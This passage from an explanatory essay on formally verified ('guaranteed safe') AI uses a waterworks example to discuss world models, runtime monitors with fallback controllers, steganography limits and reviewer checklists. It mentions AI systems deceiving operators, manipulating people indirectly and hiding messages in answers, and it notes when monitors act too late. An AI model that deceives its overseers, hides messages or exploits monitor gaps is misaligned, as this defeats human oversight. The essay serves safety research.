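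As with pedestrians, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check every possible behaviour. This can work when people affect the system through a narrow channel. Suppose the waterworks has a console with six buttons, and a developer proves that the tank won't overflow whichever buttons the operators press, in any order and at any time. The proof doesn't depend on the operators' psychology, so it holds even if the AI system has deceived them, as long as they only press buttons. It doesn't cover an operator who opens a valve with a spanner, or harm to the operators themselves, such as false beliefs.

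One supporter suggested specifying that the system may influence people's minds only by achieving its agreed goals. The critic replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly under this rule, so it should not count as "guaranteed safe".

Ammann replies by restricting the domain. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for safety to be specified formally. The approach suits subjects that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. Models of these subjects can include people when only their combined behaviour matters. For example, a water company can put useful bounds on a whole city's demand even though nobody can predict when one household will run a bath.

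Ammann also proposes a way to limit hidden messages in an AI system's answers. The system must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For example, a developer might ask for the cheapest safe pump schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. If eight schedules were acceptable instead, the choice among them could convey up to three bits, which is far too little for a persuasive message.

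Critics also complain that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann accepts that the approach is not a complete solution to AI risk, but argues that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage that people or AI systems could do. The best evidence so far comes from software. ARIA's thesis cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack exercises on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

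Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can challenge explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because an AI system needs only one plan that works, while a sound model has to cover everything that might happen, and people have to be able to read it.

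### Monitoring with a safe fallback

Another common objection is that a guarantee no longer applies once the world departs from the model. Supporters reply that the system should check its observations against the model while it runs, and switch to a trustworthy backup if the observations don't match. One critic found this odd, since monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and monitoring can provide evidence that it isn't.

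Ammann describes a design of this kind, the *black-box simplex architecture*. An advanced controller, here an AI, runs the system as long as a simpler baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. Suppose the tank's rim is at 5 metres and the baseline controller can open a spill gate. Once the gate starts to open, the water rises at most another 0.5 metres before it falls. Under the AI controller, the water rises at most 1 metre an hour, and a monitor checks the level every hour.

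If the level is below 3.5 metres, the AI controller can run for another hour, because the level will then still be below 4.5 metres and the gate can keep it below the rim. If the level is 3.5 metres or higher, the monitor opens the gate. Nobody has to prove anything about how the AI controller makes decisions, which is useful if it is a large neural network. The design depends on the two limits of 1 metre and 0.5 metres. If the water can rise by 2 metres in an hour, the monitor may act too late.

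The backup also needs a world model, which should rank lower in the information order. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup system has a smaller safety specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. An unexpected event that refutes the main model may therefore not refute the backup's. However, the main system and the backup will both fail if they rely on the same faulty water gauge. Switching the system off is often not an option, because a moving car still needs a driver.

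Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited time. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For hourly steps and ε = 0.0001, a value someone still has to justify, this bound is 0.998 over a day but only 0.42 over a year.

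How quickly a monitor can refute a bound depends on the kind of bound. One reliable measurement of a 1.2-metre rise in an hour refutes the claim that the water never rises by more than 1 metre an hour. A limit on a probability takes longer to refute. If the probability of overflow is at most 0.05 on every day, whatever happened before, then the probability of six or more overflows in 30 days is at most about 0.003, so an engineer who sees six should stop relying on the limit.

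Counting failures takes too long when disasters are rare. To support a limit of one in a million on the daily chance of overflow with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 3 million days (more than 8,000 years) without an overflow. The engineer has to monitor the causes instead, such as the inflow and the pump's response, and justify separately how the model combines them.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a less abrupt response than switching to a backup. While the system runs, the method estimates a learned world model's prediction error from observations and adjusts the safety assessment to allow for that error. This can make a safety filter less overconfident, but the next error could still be larger than any recent one.

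### What each step up the order costs

The model that allows everything is at the bottom of the information order. It is always true, so no observation can refute it. A developer can still use it to prove facts about the software alone, such as that the controller never requests more than full speed. Dalrymple and colleagues put this approach at the top of their scale of rigour for world models, where the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. But a developer can't use the model to prove that the water in the tank stays below the rim, because it allows any amount of rain.

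Each step up the order adds a claim that makes more proofs possible but may be false. Model A adds the claim that the probability of overflow lies in [0.01, 0.05], and A′ narrows this range to [0.02, 0.03]. A is true whenever A′ is true, so nobody should be more confident in A′ than in A.

Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure of A and 90% sure of A′, and assumes the worst if a model is wrong. The overall limit on the probability of overflow is then:

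- from A alone, 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0595;
- from A′ alone, 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.127.

The more precise model gives the worse limit because the reviewer is less sure that it is true. Using both models gives a better limit than using either alone. The limit is 0.03 with probability 0.90, 0.05 with probability 0.09 (when only A holds), and 1 with probability 0.01 (when neither holds), which gives a total of 0.027 + 0.0045 + 0.01 = 0.0415. Developers should therefore keep the coarser models after a refinement, along with the evidence for each. The reviewer's percentages are judgements, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

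### A checklist for reviewers

For every bound in the model, a reviewer should ask where it came from, what data could refute it, and what happens if they do. For the waterworks, the answers might look like this:

| Bound | Where it came from | What could refute it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water rises by at most 1 metre an hour | 30 years of gauge readings | One reliable reading above 1 metre | The spill gate opens, and engineers revise the bound |
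| Overflow has probability at most 0.05 on any day | The same records | Six overflows in 30 days | The backup takes over while engineers investigate |
| Rain and pump failure are independent | The modeller's assumption | Pump failures that cluster on rainy days | Engineers allow any dependence and check the proof again |
| Operators affect the tank only through the console | An inspection of the site | Someone opens a valve by hand | Engineers add the valve to the model |
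| Rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.001 | A proof based on IEEE 754 | Hardware that rounds differently | Engineers certify the network for that hardware |

The bound in the first row is probably too low if it is just the highest rise in 30 years of records. Even if the climate is stable and the years are independent, the chance that next year sets a new record is 1 in 31, or about 3%. A physical limit, such as the capacity of the inlet pipe, would be a better basis for the bound. If there is none, the modeller should add a margin and explain its size.

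A reviewer can find out which bounds the proof needs by removing them one at a time and rerunning it. Removing a bound moves the model down the order. If the proof still works, the safety claim doesn't depend on that bound, so nobody has to defend it. If the proof fails, the bound deserves scrutiny. A bound that the proof needs but that no available data could refute is a warning sign, unless it follows from a definition or another proof.

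Before deployment, the developer should decide how to respond to a refuted bound, including who has the authority to stop the system and how often staff test the backup. Every proof that used the refuted bound lapses until the bound is corrected and someone checks the proof again. The reviewer also needs evidence that the proof applies to the system in use. ARIA's thesis treats this as an open problem when proofs pass between organisations, since a regulator who receives a valid certificate may be unable to tell whether the supplier has since replaced the controller.
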